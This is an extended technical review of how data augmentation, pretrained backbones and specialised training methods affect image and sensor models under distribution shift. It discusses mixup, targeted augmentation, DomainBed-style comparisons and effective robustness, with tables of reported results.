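Random cropping, colour jitter and CutOut, which masks a square of the image, sometimes hide the feature that the network relies on, so it has to learn the other one too. Mixing images does not have this effect in the model. Instead it weakens the features of the correct class by an amount $C_2$ and strengthens those of other classes by $C_3$, so the network has to learn its features more strongly, by a factor of at least

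$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 - C_2 - C_3}$$

The factor is 3 when $C_2 = C_3 = 0.2$. This improves accuracy on noisy images. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, which both removes and mixes features.

Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fits this division. A VGG-16 network reached 63.69% without augmentation, 69.27% with random cropping, 67.41% with mixup, 71.39% with cropping and mixup together, and 71.53% with CutMix. But Li, Pan and colleagues did not measure which features the networks had learned, and their test images came from the training distribution. They also assume in their model that both features are reliable. If one of them were the background, removing parts of images at random would not train the network to favor the reliable one.

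### How mixup hinders memorisation

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the best-known way of mixing images. It combines two training examples drawn at random:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup draws the weight $\lambda$ from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, mixup turns into ERM. If $\lambda = 0.7$, a blend of a cat image and a dog image is labelled 70% cat and 30% dog.

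With mixup, the details a network could use to memorise an image appear at a different strength each time, combined with a different second image and a different label. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing some of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones. The table gives percentage error rates at the end of training, with mixup's $\alpha$ set to 8 in the first row and 32 in the others.

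| Labels replaced | Test error, ERM | Test error, mixup | Error on the replaced labels, ERM | Error on the replaced labels, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.6 | 6.4 | 0.28 | 86.32 |
| 50% | 44.6 | 12.7 | 0.64 | 85.71 |
| 80% | 73.9 | 30.9 | 0.83 | 85.44 |

ERM fitted almost all the random labels, while mixup with strong mixing fitted only slightly more than the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, however, Zhang and colleagues found that mixup improved on ERM when $\alpha$ was between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values, which mix examples more strongly, made the network underfit.

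*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that mixup is equivalent to ERM on transformed examples with random perturbations added. Mixup can still produce a different model from ERM on the original data, as an example in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) illustrates. In the example, a quarter of the examples at $x = -1$ and three quarters of those at $x = 1$ are positive. A logistic model trained by ERM fits both points exactly and predicts a 63.4% probability of a positive label at $x = 0.5$. When mixup blends the two points to create examples at $x = 0.5$, their average label is 62.5%, so mixup pulls the model away from the ERM solution.

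Mixup blends core and spurious features alike. A blend of two images of waterbirds on water still shows water, so the background still predicts the label.

### When should augmentation help under shift?

Augmentation should help if it varies what changes under the shift and preserves the evidence for the label. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea by sorting features by whether they vary between domains and whether they predict the label in new ones. In iWildCam, the animal predicts the label whichever camera took the photograph. The exact arrangement of trees differs between cameras and is spurious. The habitat also differs between cameras, but it is useful everywhere because it limits which species could appear. For example, wild elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests.

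Gao and colleagues compare three types of augmentation. Generic augmentation, such as flipping, changes details unrelated to either the domain or the label. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that differs between domains, including habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises only the spurious differences.

They analyse these in a linear model with $D$ training domains and $p$ features that vary between domains. With only a few domains, some spurious features match the label by chance, and more images from the same cameras do not remove the coincidence. Let $A$ be the extra error on new domains from ignoring all $p$ features. With unlimited examples from each domain, the extra error is:

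- at least $A(1 - D/p)$ without augmentation or with generic augmentation, if $D < p$;
- exactly $A$ with domain-invariant augmentation, however many domains there are;
- at most roughly proportional to $A \log D / D$ with targeted augmentation, once there are enough domains.

For example, suppose there are 200 domains and 505 domain-dependent features, of which only 5 are useful, and these features vary ten times as much between domains as within them. The bounds then give at least 60% of $A$ without augmentation and at most 6% with targeted augmentation. In simulations with only 5,000 examples in total, generic augmentation also helped, because it kept the model from memorising individual examples.

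Gao and colleagues then designed a targeted augmentation for each of three real datasets. For iWildCam, they cut out the animals and pasted them onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species. For BirdCalls, a set of audio recordings, they pasted bird calls into other recordings from the same region and varied the sound level. For comparison, they also pasted the animals and calls onto backgrounds from any camera or region, which discards the information about habitat. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every species equally.

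| Dataset | No augmentation | Any background | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| BirdCalls | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

Most of the gain came from simply varying the background. Keeping the habitat the same added another 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls. For Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues varied the colours of the two tissue stains. Accuracy at the new hospital was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods, which included DANN, CORAL and IRM.

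The gains were smaller with a stronger backbone. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, targeted augmentation raised its accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1% and its score on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5. The method also requires knowing in advance which features are spurious, and on iWildCam it needs outlines of the animals. Targeted augmentation is still ERM in the sense that it minimises an average loss, but it builds in knowledge of the shift that generic augmentation lacks.

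### Images from generative models

Image generators could remove the need to design each augmentation by hand, but their usefulness under distribution shift depends on their training data. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained four types of generator only on the classifier's training set, then added the generated images to that set. Across six datasets and four classifier architectures, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Generators whose images differed more from real ones tended to help less, and ordinary augmentation produced most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps.

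Kua and Song did not test distribution shift, but such a generator probably would not help much with it. If it was trained only on images of waterbirds over water, it will tend to produce more of them.

A generator trained on outside data can add information that the original training set lacks. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, tested methods based on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. They generated additional images from 20 DomainNet photographs per class. One of the best methods, Diff-Mix, blends classes by placing an object from one class in the surroundings of another. The table shows a classifier's accuracy when trained with and without Diff-Mix images.

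| Test images | Without generated images | With Diff-Mix |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 24.52 | 49.68 |
| Clip art | 6.43 | 31.59 |
| Paintings | 6.03 | 24.67 |
| Sketches | 2.28 | 24.90 |
| Quick line drawings | 0.78 | 4.99 |

Li, Shi and colleagues describe the test styles as completely unseen during training, but they had adapted the prompts to name the different styles, and Stable Diffusion had presumably already seen many sketches and paintings. The gains were smallest for quick line drawings, which Li, Shi and colleagues think are too different from anything the generator can produce. The classifier benefited from the generator's pretraining, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of augmentation. Kua and Song cite two studies in which real images retrieved from a generator's pretraining data were at least as useful as generated ones.

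Even a well-trained generator has to produce images that resemble the target data. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) reports that edited images consistently beat ordinary augmentation when the added camouflage was similar enough to the camouflage in the target images.

### How augmentation can do harm

Augmentation reduces accuracy if it destroys the evidence for the label. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, mixup and CutMix sometimes did worse than no augmentation, perhaps because blending two tissue patches also blends the shapes of their cells. Wiles and colleagues found that colour jitter lowers accuracy on tissue slides, although it helps on coloured shapes.

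The risk is greater when classes differ only in small details. Li, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to recognise bird species from five images each. Accuracy was 52.24% without mixing, 48.51% with mixup and 35.47% with CutMix. Generated images can also show the wrong species. On a set of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, all four generative methods reduced accuracy, from 41.88% to between 32.91% and 38.96%. When the model only had to name the broader biological order, the best method raised accuracy slightly, from 54.96% to 55.42%.

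Mixup can also cause problems without destroying such details. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the ordinary training loss, though mixup does minimise that loss under mild conditions. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) reports that training with mixup for too long can reduce accuracy on new data.

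Geiping and colleagues cite evidence that augmentation often improves accuracy on some classes at the expense of others, so a gain in average accuracy can hide losses on individual classes.

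## How much depends on the pretrained model and augmentation, and how much on the training method?

In DomainBed, every training method started from the same pretrained network and used the same augmentation. To measure how much the network and augmentation contribute, researchers have to vary them too. Wiles and colleagues did this in 2021, changing one at a time. Later studies combined several backbones with several training methods.

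### Adding one ingredient at a time

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 models. Their baseline was a ResNet with random initial weights and no augmentation. They then tried these changes separately:

- other architectures, including a vision transformer and a simple fully connected network;
- four recipes for ordinary augmentation;
- learned augmentation, in which an image generator redraws each training image with another colour, hospital or camera site;
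- five domain-generalisation methods, including IRM, CORAL and DANN;
- two adaptive methods, one of which trains a second network with more weight on the examples that the first found difficult;
- pretraining on ImageNet, or learning features from the training images without labels.

Four of the six datasets show simple objects, such as coloured shapes or toys, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Wiles and colleagues created their three kinds of shift by varying how many training images had rare attributes or rare combinations of attributes.

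Learned augmentation gave the most consistent gains under spurious correlation. Pretraining did best under low-data drift, and both pretraining and ordinary augmentation did well under unseen data shift. This fits the mechanisms described earlier. Redrawing an image in a random colour breaks the link between colour and label, and pretraining reduces the number of examples needed, which matters most when a group has few examples. But learned augmentation needs every training image to be labelled with its attribute, just as GroupDRO needs group labels.

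The domain-generalisation methods were rarely much better than ordinary augmentation. DANN was the best of them, mainly when some attribute values were rare or absent in training.

The large gains from pretraining were on the four datasets of simple objects. On Camelyon17 images from a new hospital, augmentation or DANN did best. On iWildCam images from new cameras, the best models were a vision transformer and the fully connected network, neither of them pretrained. Part of the gain on simple objects may have come from image size, because Wiles and colleagues enlarged every image to 224 by 224 pixels for the pretrained network, and the images in three of those datasets are only 64 by 64.

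The benefits of augmentation were just as uneven. Colour jitter helps on coloured shapes but not on tissue slides, and inverting the colours helped on two datasets and hurt on three. Ordinary augmentation also did poorly when the whole training set was small, while pretraining and learned augmentation still helped.

Even the choice of label affected how much the choice of method mattered. The methods performed differently when the task was to name a shape in an unseen colour, but all were almost perfect when Wiles and colleagues reversed the task and had the models name the colour of an unseen shape.

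### Why Wiles and DomainBed can both be right

Wiles and colleagues found progress over ERM and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not, partly because only DomainBed includes pretraining and augmentation in ERM. Let $A$ be accuracy under shift, $P$ pretraining, $D$ data augmentation and $S$ a specialised method. Wiles and colleagues measured gains over a bare network:

$$A(P) - A(\varnothing), \qquad A(D) - A(\varnothing), \qquad A(S) - A(\varnothing)$$

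DomainBed measures what the specialised method adds once the other two are in place:

$$A(P, D, S) - A(P, D)$$

Suppose a bare network scores 60%, a specialised method alone 65%, pretraining with augmentation 75%, and all three together 75.5%. Pretraining and augmentation add 15 points to the bare network, and the specialised method adds 5. But when the method is added on top of pretraining and augmentation, as in DomainBed, it adds only half a point. This would happen if pretraining and augmentation already corrected most of the mistakes that the specialised method corrects.

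The definitions do not explain the whole difference, because the datasets and shifts differ too. Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset built around a spurious correlation, the type of shift on which learned augmentation did best. The two teams largely agree that the gains from domain-generalisation methods are small and depend on the dataset.

Neither design can show whether the gains really overlap. That would require testing the same specialised method with and without pretraining.

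### Seven backbones and five training procedures

Liu and colleagues tested all 35 combinations of seven backbones and five training procedures on five datasets, repeating each run three or five times, for a total of 1,330 models. They trained about 3,000 more to choose hyperparameters.

Six of the seven pretrained models were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), each pretrained with MoCo, with labels on the smaller ImageNet, or with labels on the larger one. The seventh was a ViT pretrained with MAE. Three of the five training procedures were ERM with ordinary augmentation, ERM with mixup, and ERM with GroupMix, a version of mixup that uses group labels. The other two were GroupDRO and CORAL, also with augmentation.

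The table shows the lowest and highest average scores. Each backbone's score is averaged over all five procedures, and each procedure's score is averaged over all seven backbones. The scores are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and FMoW, macro F1 for iWildCam, and accuracy on new domains for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Backbones | Procedures | Procedures without GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
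| Waterbirds | 81.7 to 89.5 | 82.4 to 88.0 | 82.4 to 86.3 |
| FMoW | 35.3 to 39.3 | 36.6 to 37.7 | 36.6 to 37.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 82.2 to 94.3 | 90.3 to 91.4 | 90.3 to 91.1 |
| iWildCam | 24.9 to 38.0 | 18.0 to 37.0 | 35.4 to 37.0 |
| DomainNet | 38.4 to 47.7 | 37.8 to 45.8 | 44.2 to 45.8 |

GroupDRO did badly on iWildCam and DomainNet. Choosing among the other four training procedures made much less difference than choosing the backbone. The range of results across backbones was twice as wide as the range across those four procedures on Waterbirds, and more than three times as wide on the other datasets. Having seven backbones and only four procedures can hardly explain differences this large, although more options do tend to give a wider range.

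The contrast is largest on Camelyon17, where individual combinations ranged from 78.9% to 94.7%. Much of that range comes from one backbone, the ResNet-50 pretrained on the smaller ImageNet, whose results also had a standard deviation of up to 11.6 points between runs. The other six backbones averaged between 90.5% and 94.3%, still a wider range than that of the procedures.

The Camelyon17 averages for each training procedure may also be unreliable. For three of the seven backbones, Liu and colleagues list the same mean and standard deviation for mixup as for CORAL, which looks like a copying error.

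The weak ResNet-50 may partly explain why pretraining failed on Camelyon17 in the earlier experiments. Wiles and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and they tested no other pretrained network on this dataset. Their result is therefore poor evidence against pretraining in general.

No backbone was best on every dataset. The MAE backbone had the highest average on FMoW and Camelyon17 but the lowest on iWildCam. Liu and colleagues point out that satellite images and tissue slides are full of detail and have no main object, which suits a network trained to fill in missing patches. Recognising an animal may depend more on the object categories that a network learns from labels. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, which covered only five datasets.

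More pretraining data helped in most cases, though not reliably. With ERM and ordinary augmentation, pretraining the ViT on the larger ImageNet instead of the smaller one raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.3% to 88.5%, but on iWildCam and DomainNet the score changed by no more than 0.3 points. ResNet-50 gained only 2.2 points on Waterbirds but about nine on each of the other two datasets.

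The training method still mattered on Waterbirds. GroupDRO averaged 88.0%, compared with 82.5% for ERM with ordinary augmentation, and did best on six of the seven backbones. Its lead over ERM was 10.7 points on the backbone where ERM did worst and 4.1 points on the one where ERM did best, so a good backbone provided some of the benefit of GroupDRO, but not all of it.

These runs may understate GroupDRO's performance. With the standard ResNet-50, it scored 87.6% in the main experiment, but Liu and colleagues also cite a published result of 91.4%.

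All seven backbones were pretrained, so the experiment compares kinds of pretraining and does not measure the gain over starting from random weights.

### Group labels in the Waterbirds baseline

Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues tested augmentation on each dataset's default network. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 80.7%. Some of this gain may have come from the group-balanced batches they also used on Waterbirds, since balancing alone can raise worst-group accuracy.

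They do not say whether the 63.7% run also used balanced batches. The fall in average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.6% as worst-group accuracy rose suggests that it did not. This trade-off is expected when training shifts weight from large groups to small ones. On FMoW, where they used ordinary batches, augmentation left worst-group accuracy at 34.8%. The effect of augmentation on Waterbirds is therefore unknown, and part of the 17 points probably comes from balancing.

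GroupMix uses group information more directly. It gives group $j$, with $n_j$ training images, the weight

$$g_j = \frac{\exp(C/\sqrt{n_j})}{\sum_k \exp(C/\sqrt{n_k})}$$

and multiplies each image's share of the blended label by its group's weight:

$$\tilde y = g_1 \lambda y_1 + g_2 (1-\lambda) y_2$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the weights of the two images' groups. With these weights, an error on an image from a small group adds more to the loss. Liu and colleagues tried values of $C$ from 1 to 30. The four Waterbirds groups have almost equal weights at $C = 1$, but at $C = 30$ the waterbirds on land get about 81% of the total weight and the landbirds on land about 2%.

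Liu and colleagues report a best "ERM" result of 92.6% on Waterbirds, equal to their best GroupDRO result, but it used a variant of GroupMix. Without GroupMix, the best ERM result is 88.5%, and even that used balanced batches. So the study does not show that plain training matches GroupDRO on Waterbirds, which affects one of the paper's main claims.

The claim is better supported on Camelyon17, where ERM used ordinary batches. With the MAE backbone, ordinary mixup reached 94.4%, GroupMix 94.5%, and CORAL 94.7%.

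Results on Camelyon17 also show how unequal augmentation can distort a comparison. On the default network, ERM scored 70.8% without augmentation, 82.0% with ordinary augmentation and 91.8% with mixup. The same table lists GroupDRO at 68.4% and CORAL at 59.5%, apparently without augmentation. In the main experiment, where every procedure used augmentation and a pretrained backbone, ERM with ordinary augmentation averaged 91.1% and CORAL 90.3%, a gap of 0.8 points rather than 22.5.

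### Pretraining on motion data

Napoli and Borin crossed 13 training objectives with five ways of setting the initial weights and four versions of the architecture, which is the kind of experiment needed to see whether the gains from each overlap. They tested the resulting 260 recipes for each of four networks on phone-sensor data from unseen datasets and unseen phone positions, such as the shin or upper arm.

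Changing only the objective rarely helped. The largest gain on new datasets was 0.8 points, from ERM++, and it was not statistically significant.

The effect of pretraining depended on its data. Napoli and Borin pretrained networks with each of two self-supervised methods, using either the source domains or ExtraSensory, an external collection of phone data. The better method, TF-C, trains a network to match time and frequency descriptions of the same signal. Pretraining with TF-C on the source domains raised accuracy at new phone positions by a significant 1.9 points.

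TF-C brought no clear benefit on new datasets. Averaged over all the hyperparameters tried, pretraining with TF-C on the source domains lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and pretraining on ExtraSensory lowered it by 1.5 points. Pretraining on ExtraSensory was especially harmful to one of the four networks. Napoli and Borin infer that pretraining works better when its data resemble the source data.

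Unlike pretraining on ImageNet, pretraining on the source domains adds no new data, so the network cannot learn about people or phones absent from the training set. Its gains of one or two points are therefore a poor guide to how much a large and varied pretraining set could help.

Some changes helped only in combination. For one small convolutional network tested at new phone positions, ERM++ alone lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and pretraining alone lowered it by 2.0. DDG, an architectural change that adapts the network's filters to each input, lowered it by 0.2 on its own. ERM++ and DDG together raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and all three raised it by 5.8.

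This is the opposite of overlap, so testing ingredients separately can miss useful combinations. However, Napoli and Borin ranked 260 recipes by their accuracy on the target domains, so some of the top recipes' advantage is probably luck.

### Driving under several changes at once

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured a much larger effect of pretraining in simulated driving. They trained networks to steer on rural roads in dry summer daylight, with other cars around. They then changed up to three of five conditions at once (scene, season, weather, time of day and type of road user). They trained every network by minimising the average squared error, which is plain training, though for regression instead of classification.

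The table gives average success rates under changed conditions. In the last three rows, the pretrained image encoder stays fixed and only a small ViT on top of it learns to drive.

| Input to the driving network | Driving network | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | Fully connected | 36.9% |
| Raw images | Convolutional | 40.4% |
| Raw images | ViT | 57.2% |
| DINO features (self-supervised) | ViT | 84.0% |
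| CLIP features (image-text) | ViT | 86.4% |
| BLIP-2 features (image-text) | ViT | 88.5% |

Networks with pretrained features had success rates 27 to 31 percentage points higher than the best network trained on raw images. The gap was even larger with three changes at once. In that case, the ViT trained on raw images succeeded 49.4% of the time, compared with 85% to 90% for the networks with pretrained features.

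More driving data helped far less. Mallak and Maalouf attribute a gain of 11.8 points to increasing the number of recorded drives from 5 to 14, but their smaller training set came from spring and the larger one from summer. When both sets came from summer, the gain was only 4.8 points.

The pretrained encoders also add a great deal of computation, so these networks differ in more than pretraining. BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per decision, compared with 17 milliseconds for the raw-image ViT. Each test drive lasted less than seven seconds. Mallak and Maalouf tested no specialised method, so the experiment cannot show whether applying one to the raw-image networks would have matched the benefit of the pretrained encoders.

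Even with pretrained features, the network still failed often in some conditions. In a city on a dry summer day, the network with BLIP-2 features succeeded only 60.6% of the time. Adding night drives on rural roads to its training data raised this to 70.1%, so the variety of the driving data still mattered.

### Telling real faces from fake ones

Face anti-spoofing means detecting when someone holds a printed photograph or a screen in front of a face-recognition camera. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 15 pretrained networks in the same way on three datasets and tested them on a fourth. Their main measure is AUC, the probability that the network gives a random real face a higher score than a random fake.

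Average AUC ranged from 76.6% to 96.3% across backbones. The lowest score came from a very small network, so size explains part of the range. The best backbone was DINOv2 with registers, a self-supervised ViT with extra tokens that reduce noise in its attention. The six best backbones were within 1.3 points of one another, so the choice among them mattered little. One of the six, the Swin Transformer, was pretrained on labeled data.

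At this stage, Feng and colleagues had used no task-specific augmentation or specialised loss. Even so, DINOv2's average AUC was higher than the published figures for six of the twelve specialised methods they list for image-only networks.

They then built a stronger baseline by adding simulated printing and screen artefacts, mixing patches of real and fake faces, and introducing a loss for individual patches. Together, these changes raised the average AUC by 1.4 points to 97.7%, slightly above the best specialised method's 97.5%. But three specialised methods had lower average error rates than the baseline's 7.6%, with the best at 6.5%. Methods that also use language models did better still, with an AUC of at least 99.0% and an error rate of at most about 3%.

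The baseline had its clearest advantage when training data were less varied. When trained on only two datasets, it had error rates of 8.3% and 12.1% on the other two, while the lowest published rate for other image-only methods was 15.1% on each. This would be expected if pretraining reduces the amount of task data needed. But the published methods used various backbones, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain those methods with DINOv2, so the advantage could shrink if every method started from the same network.

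## Which failures under distribution shift can pretraining repair?

Pretrained features raised success rates in Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests by about 30 percentage points when conditions changed. But on CelebA, Bayat and colleagues' ERM model misclassified more than half of the worst group, even though it also started from a pretrained network. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) offer an explanation in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, arguing that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data but does not correct for biases in that data, such as the link between gender and hair colour.

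### Accuracy on the line

Suppose researchers train many networks from scratch on the same data and plot each network's accuracy on shifted test data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. The points often lie close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The line is straightest on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the accuracy that the line predicts under the shift is

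$$\hat A_{\text{shift}} = \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ordinary}}) + b\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from a fit to the models trained from scratch. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness, the height of a model above this line:

$$\text{ER} = A_{\text{shift}} - \hat A_{\text{shift}}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.84$, for example, the line predicts 50% accuracy under the shift for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 67% for a model with 90%. A pretrained model with 90% ordinary accuracy and 75% under the shift therefore has an effective robustness of 8 points. If it scored only 67% under the shift, its effective robustness would be zero, although it would still be 17 points better under the shift than the model with 80% ordinary accuracy.

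Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted such lines to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then measured 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.80 points. This was true of even the largest, which had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, some of the same models were far above the line.

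### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain this contrast with a theorem about logistic regression. With labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the loss and its gradient are

$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\big), \qquad \nabla L(w) = -\sum_i \frac{y_i\, x_i}{1 + e^{y_i\, w \cdot x_i}}$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If these inputs all lie in a subspace $W$ smaller than the input space, every gradient lies in $W$ too. Gradient descent changes the weights $w$ only by multiples of gradients, so the part of $w$ perpendicular to $W$ keeps its initial value.

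The part inside $W$ behaves in the opposite way. The loss is strictly convex there, so if it has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches the same weights $w^*$ from any starting point. The final weights are therefore

$$\hat w = w^* + P_{\perp} w_{\text{init}}$$

where $P_{\perp}$ projects onto the directions perpendicular to $W$. For an input inside $W$, the second term adds nothing to the score, and pretraining makes no difference. For an input outside $W$, it can decide the prediction.

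For example, suppose that inputs have two coordinates, but the second is zero in all the training data. The first is either 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 88% of the examples. Gradient descent then brings the first weight to 2 from any starting point and never changes the second. A model that starts from weights $(0, 0)$ ends at $(2, 0)$, while one that starts from pretrained weights $(0, 1.5)$ ends at $(2, 1.5)$. For the test input $(-0.5, 1)$ with label $+1$, their scores are

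$$2(-0.5) + 0(1) = -1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2(-0.5) + 1.5(1) = 0.5$$

so only the pretrained model is right. On inputs whose second coordinate is zero, the two models always agree.

The surviving weights can also do harm. A pretrained second weight of −1.5 would have lowered the score to −2.5. In a real case cited by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Salman and colleagues pretrained a network on ImageNet, which has a "tennis ball" class, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which doesn't. Adding tennis balls to the images strongly affected this network but had little effect on one trained from scratch.

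### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Real data rarely lie in an exact subspace, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues restate the idea in terms of support. Under their rule, pretraining adds effective robustness only when the shift is out-of-support, such as a move from daytime to night-time photographs. Reversing a spurious correlation is an in-support shift if the training data contain exceptions to it.

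*Contextures* (2025) draws a similar boundary, but treats in-support shifts as the only ones that need studying for models pretrained on very broad data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define support by the fine-tuning data, so sketches missing from that data count as new even if the pretraining data contained them.

They tested the rule by altering ImageNet in four ways:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
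|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are four times as common as the other 500 | The frequencies are reversed | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

The line for each shift came from a single vision transformer trained from scratch and tested at different stages of training. After fine-tuning, the pretrained models, CLIP and another vision transformer called AugReg, both had close to zero effective robustness on the two in-support shifts and substantial effective robustness on the other two. Neither training a linear probe before full fine-tuning nor starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier changed this pattern.

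The pretrained models had some effective robustness in two exceptional cases. In the first, 90% of the training images had their class's tint instead of 50%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this shift is nearly out-of-support because other tints have become rare. In the second, they fine-tuned CLIP's zero-shot classifier very gently, with a low learning rate or few passes through the data. The classifier kept some effective robustness to the spurious tint but was less accurate on both ordinary and shifted images. The rule therefore applies to models tuned for the highest accuracy on ordinary images, which is how engineers usually tune them.

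### Splitting natural test sets

Natural shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those of a shifted test set. Its output gives an estimate of how much more likely an image $x$ is under the training distribution than under the shifted one:

$$\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{train} \mid x)}{P(\text{shift} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{shift})}{P(\text{train})}$$

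They counted an image as out-of-support if this ratio was below 0.2. The third test set in the table, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Average effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very small on both parts |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |
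| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |

The results for sketches and renditions fit the rule, but the in-support samples are small. With only 162 in-support sketches, each one changes accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The out-of-support images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. To account for this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave more weight to out-of-support images that were about as hard for the models trained from scratch as the in-support images. The difference in effective robustness shrank but remained substantial.

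An out-of-support label from the splitting method does not guarantee that extrapolation is the problem or that pretraining will help. The method labels four fifths of ImageNet-V2 as out-of-support, although the in-support and out-of-support images are hard to tell apart by eye and pretraining provides almost no effective robustness on either. A sensitive classifier can evidently separate two sets of photographs by differences that hardly affect object recognition. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think accuracy falls on ImageNet-V2 because it has more difficult examples, as its creators suggested.

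### Do pretraining and debiasing add up?

If pretraining and debiasing correct different failures, a model should benefit from both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested the same debiasing method with and without pretraining on FMoW, where a model has to cope with later years and also do well in every world region. The pretrained model was a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50. The debiasing method was deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, here with equal total weight for each region. Pretraining and debiasing each raised effective robustness for the worst region, and combining them raised it most.

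For pretraining and debiasing separately, they also listed the images that a baseline model usually got wrong and the change usually corrected. The two lists hardly overlapped, and combining the changes corrected most of the images on both. This is good evidence that the benefits differ. However, the retraining used validation data from outside the training distribution, so the debiasing step may also have helped the model adapt to newer images.

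The evidence from a second experiment is weaker. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave 80% of CIFAR-10's training images a tint specific to their class, then tested on randomly tinted images with a black border. Pretraining was expected to help with the border, and training on randomly tinted images was expected to help with the bias toward using tint to predict class. Combining them gave the highest accuracy under the shift but not the highest effective robustness, and the sets of images corrected by each method overlapped more than in the first experiment. Every test image had both a border and a random tint, so correcting one problem was often not enough to classify an image correctly.

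### Fine-tuning on 64 images

If pretraining handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning data may only need to be unbiased, not diverse. A small dataset takes much less work to debias than a large one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA's hair-colour task.

They used the image editor InstructPix2Pix on photographs of women to change blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond. They discarded any changes outside the hair. They included both the original and the edited copy of each photograph in the new dataset, so that age, hairstyle and other attributes no longer predicted hair colour.

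A CLIP model fine-tuned on only 64 of these images had high average accuracy and high effective robustness for the worst group, while the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA's biased training set had little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the debiased images also had high effective robustness, but their accuracy was much lower even with many more images. The pretrained model also generalized better from women to men. Choosing equal numbers of blond and non-blond women worked too, though not as well as using the edited pairs.

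Some of the robustness may come from the classifier CLIP started with rather than from the 64 images. This was a zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond", which CelebA's bias could not have affected. Fine-tuning made only 16 updates to the weights, one for each pass through the 64 images, compared with thousands for the full dataset. The classifier may therefore have hardly changed, as in the experiments with gentle fine-tuning. Testing it before fine-tuning would show how much the images added. The procedure also needed more than 64 labelled images, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate by averaging results over 32 datasets of this size.

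### What can zero effective robustness hide?

Effective robustness excludes any gain that usually comes with higher ordinary accuracy. If pretraining raises average and worst-group accuracy along their usual trend line, the worst group benefits but effective robustness is zero. The claim that "pretraining does not address bias" is therefore too strong for someone who only wants fewer errors on minority groups.

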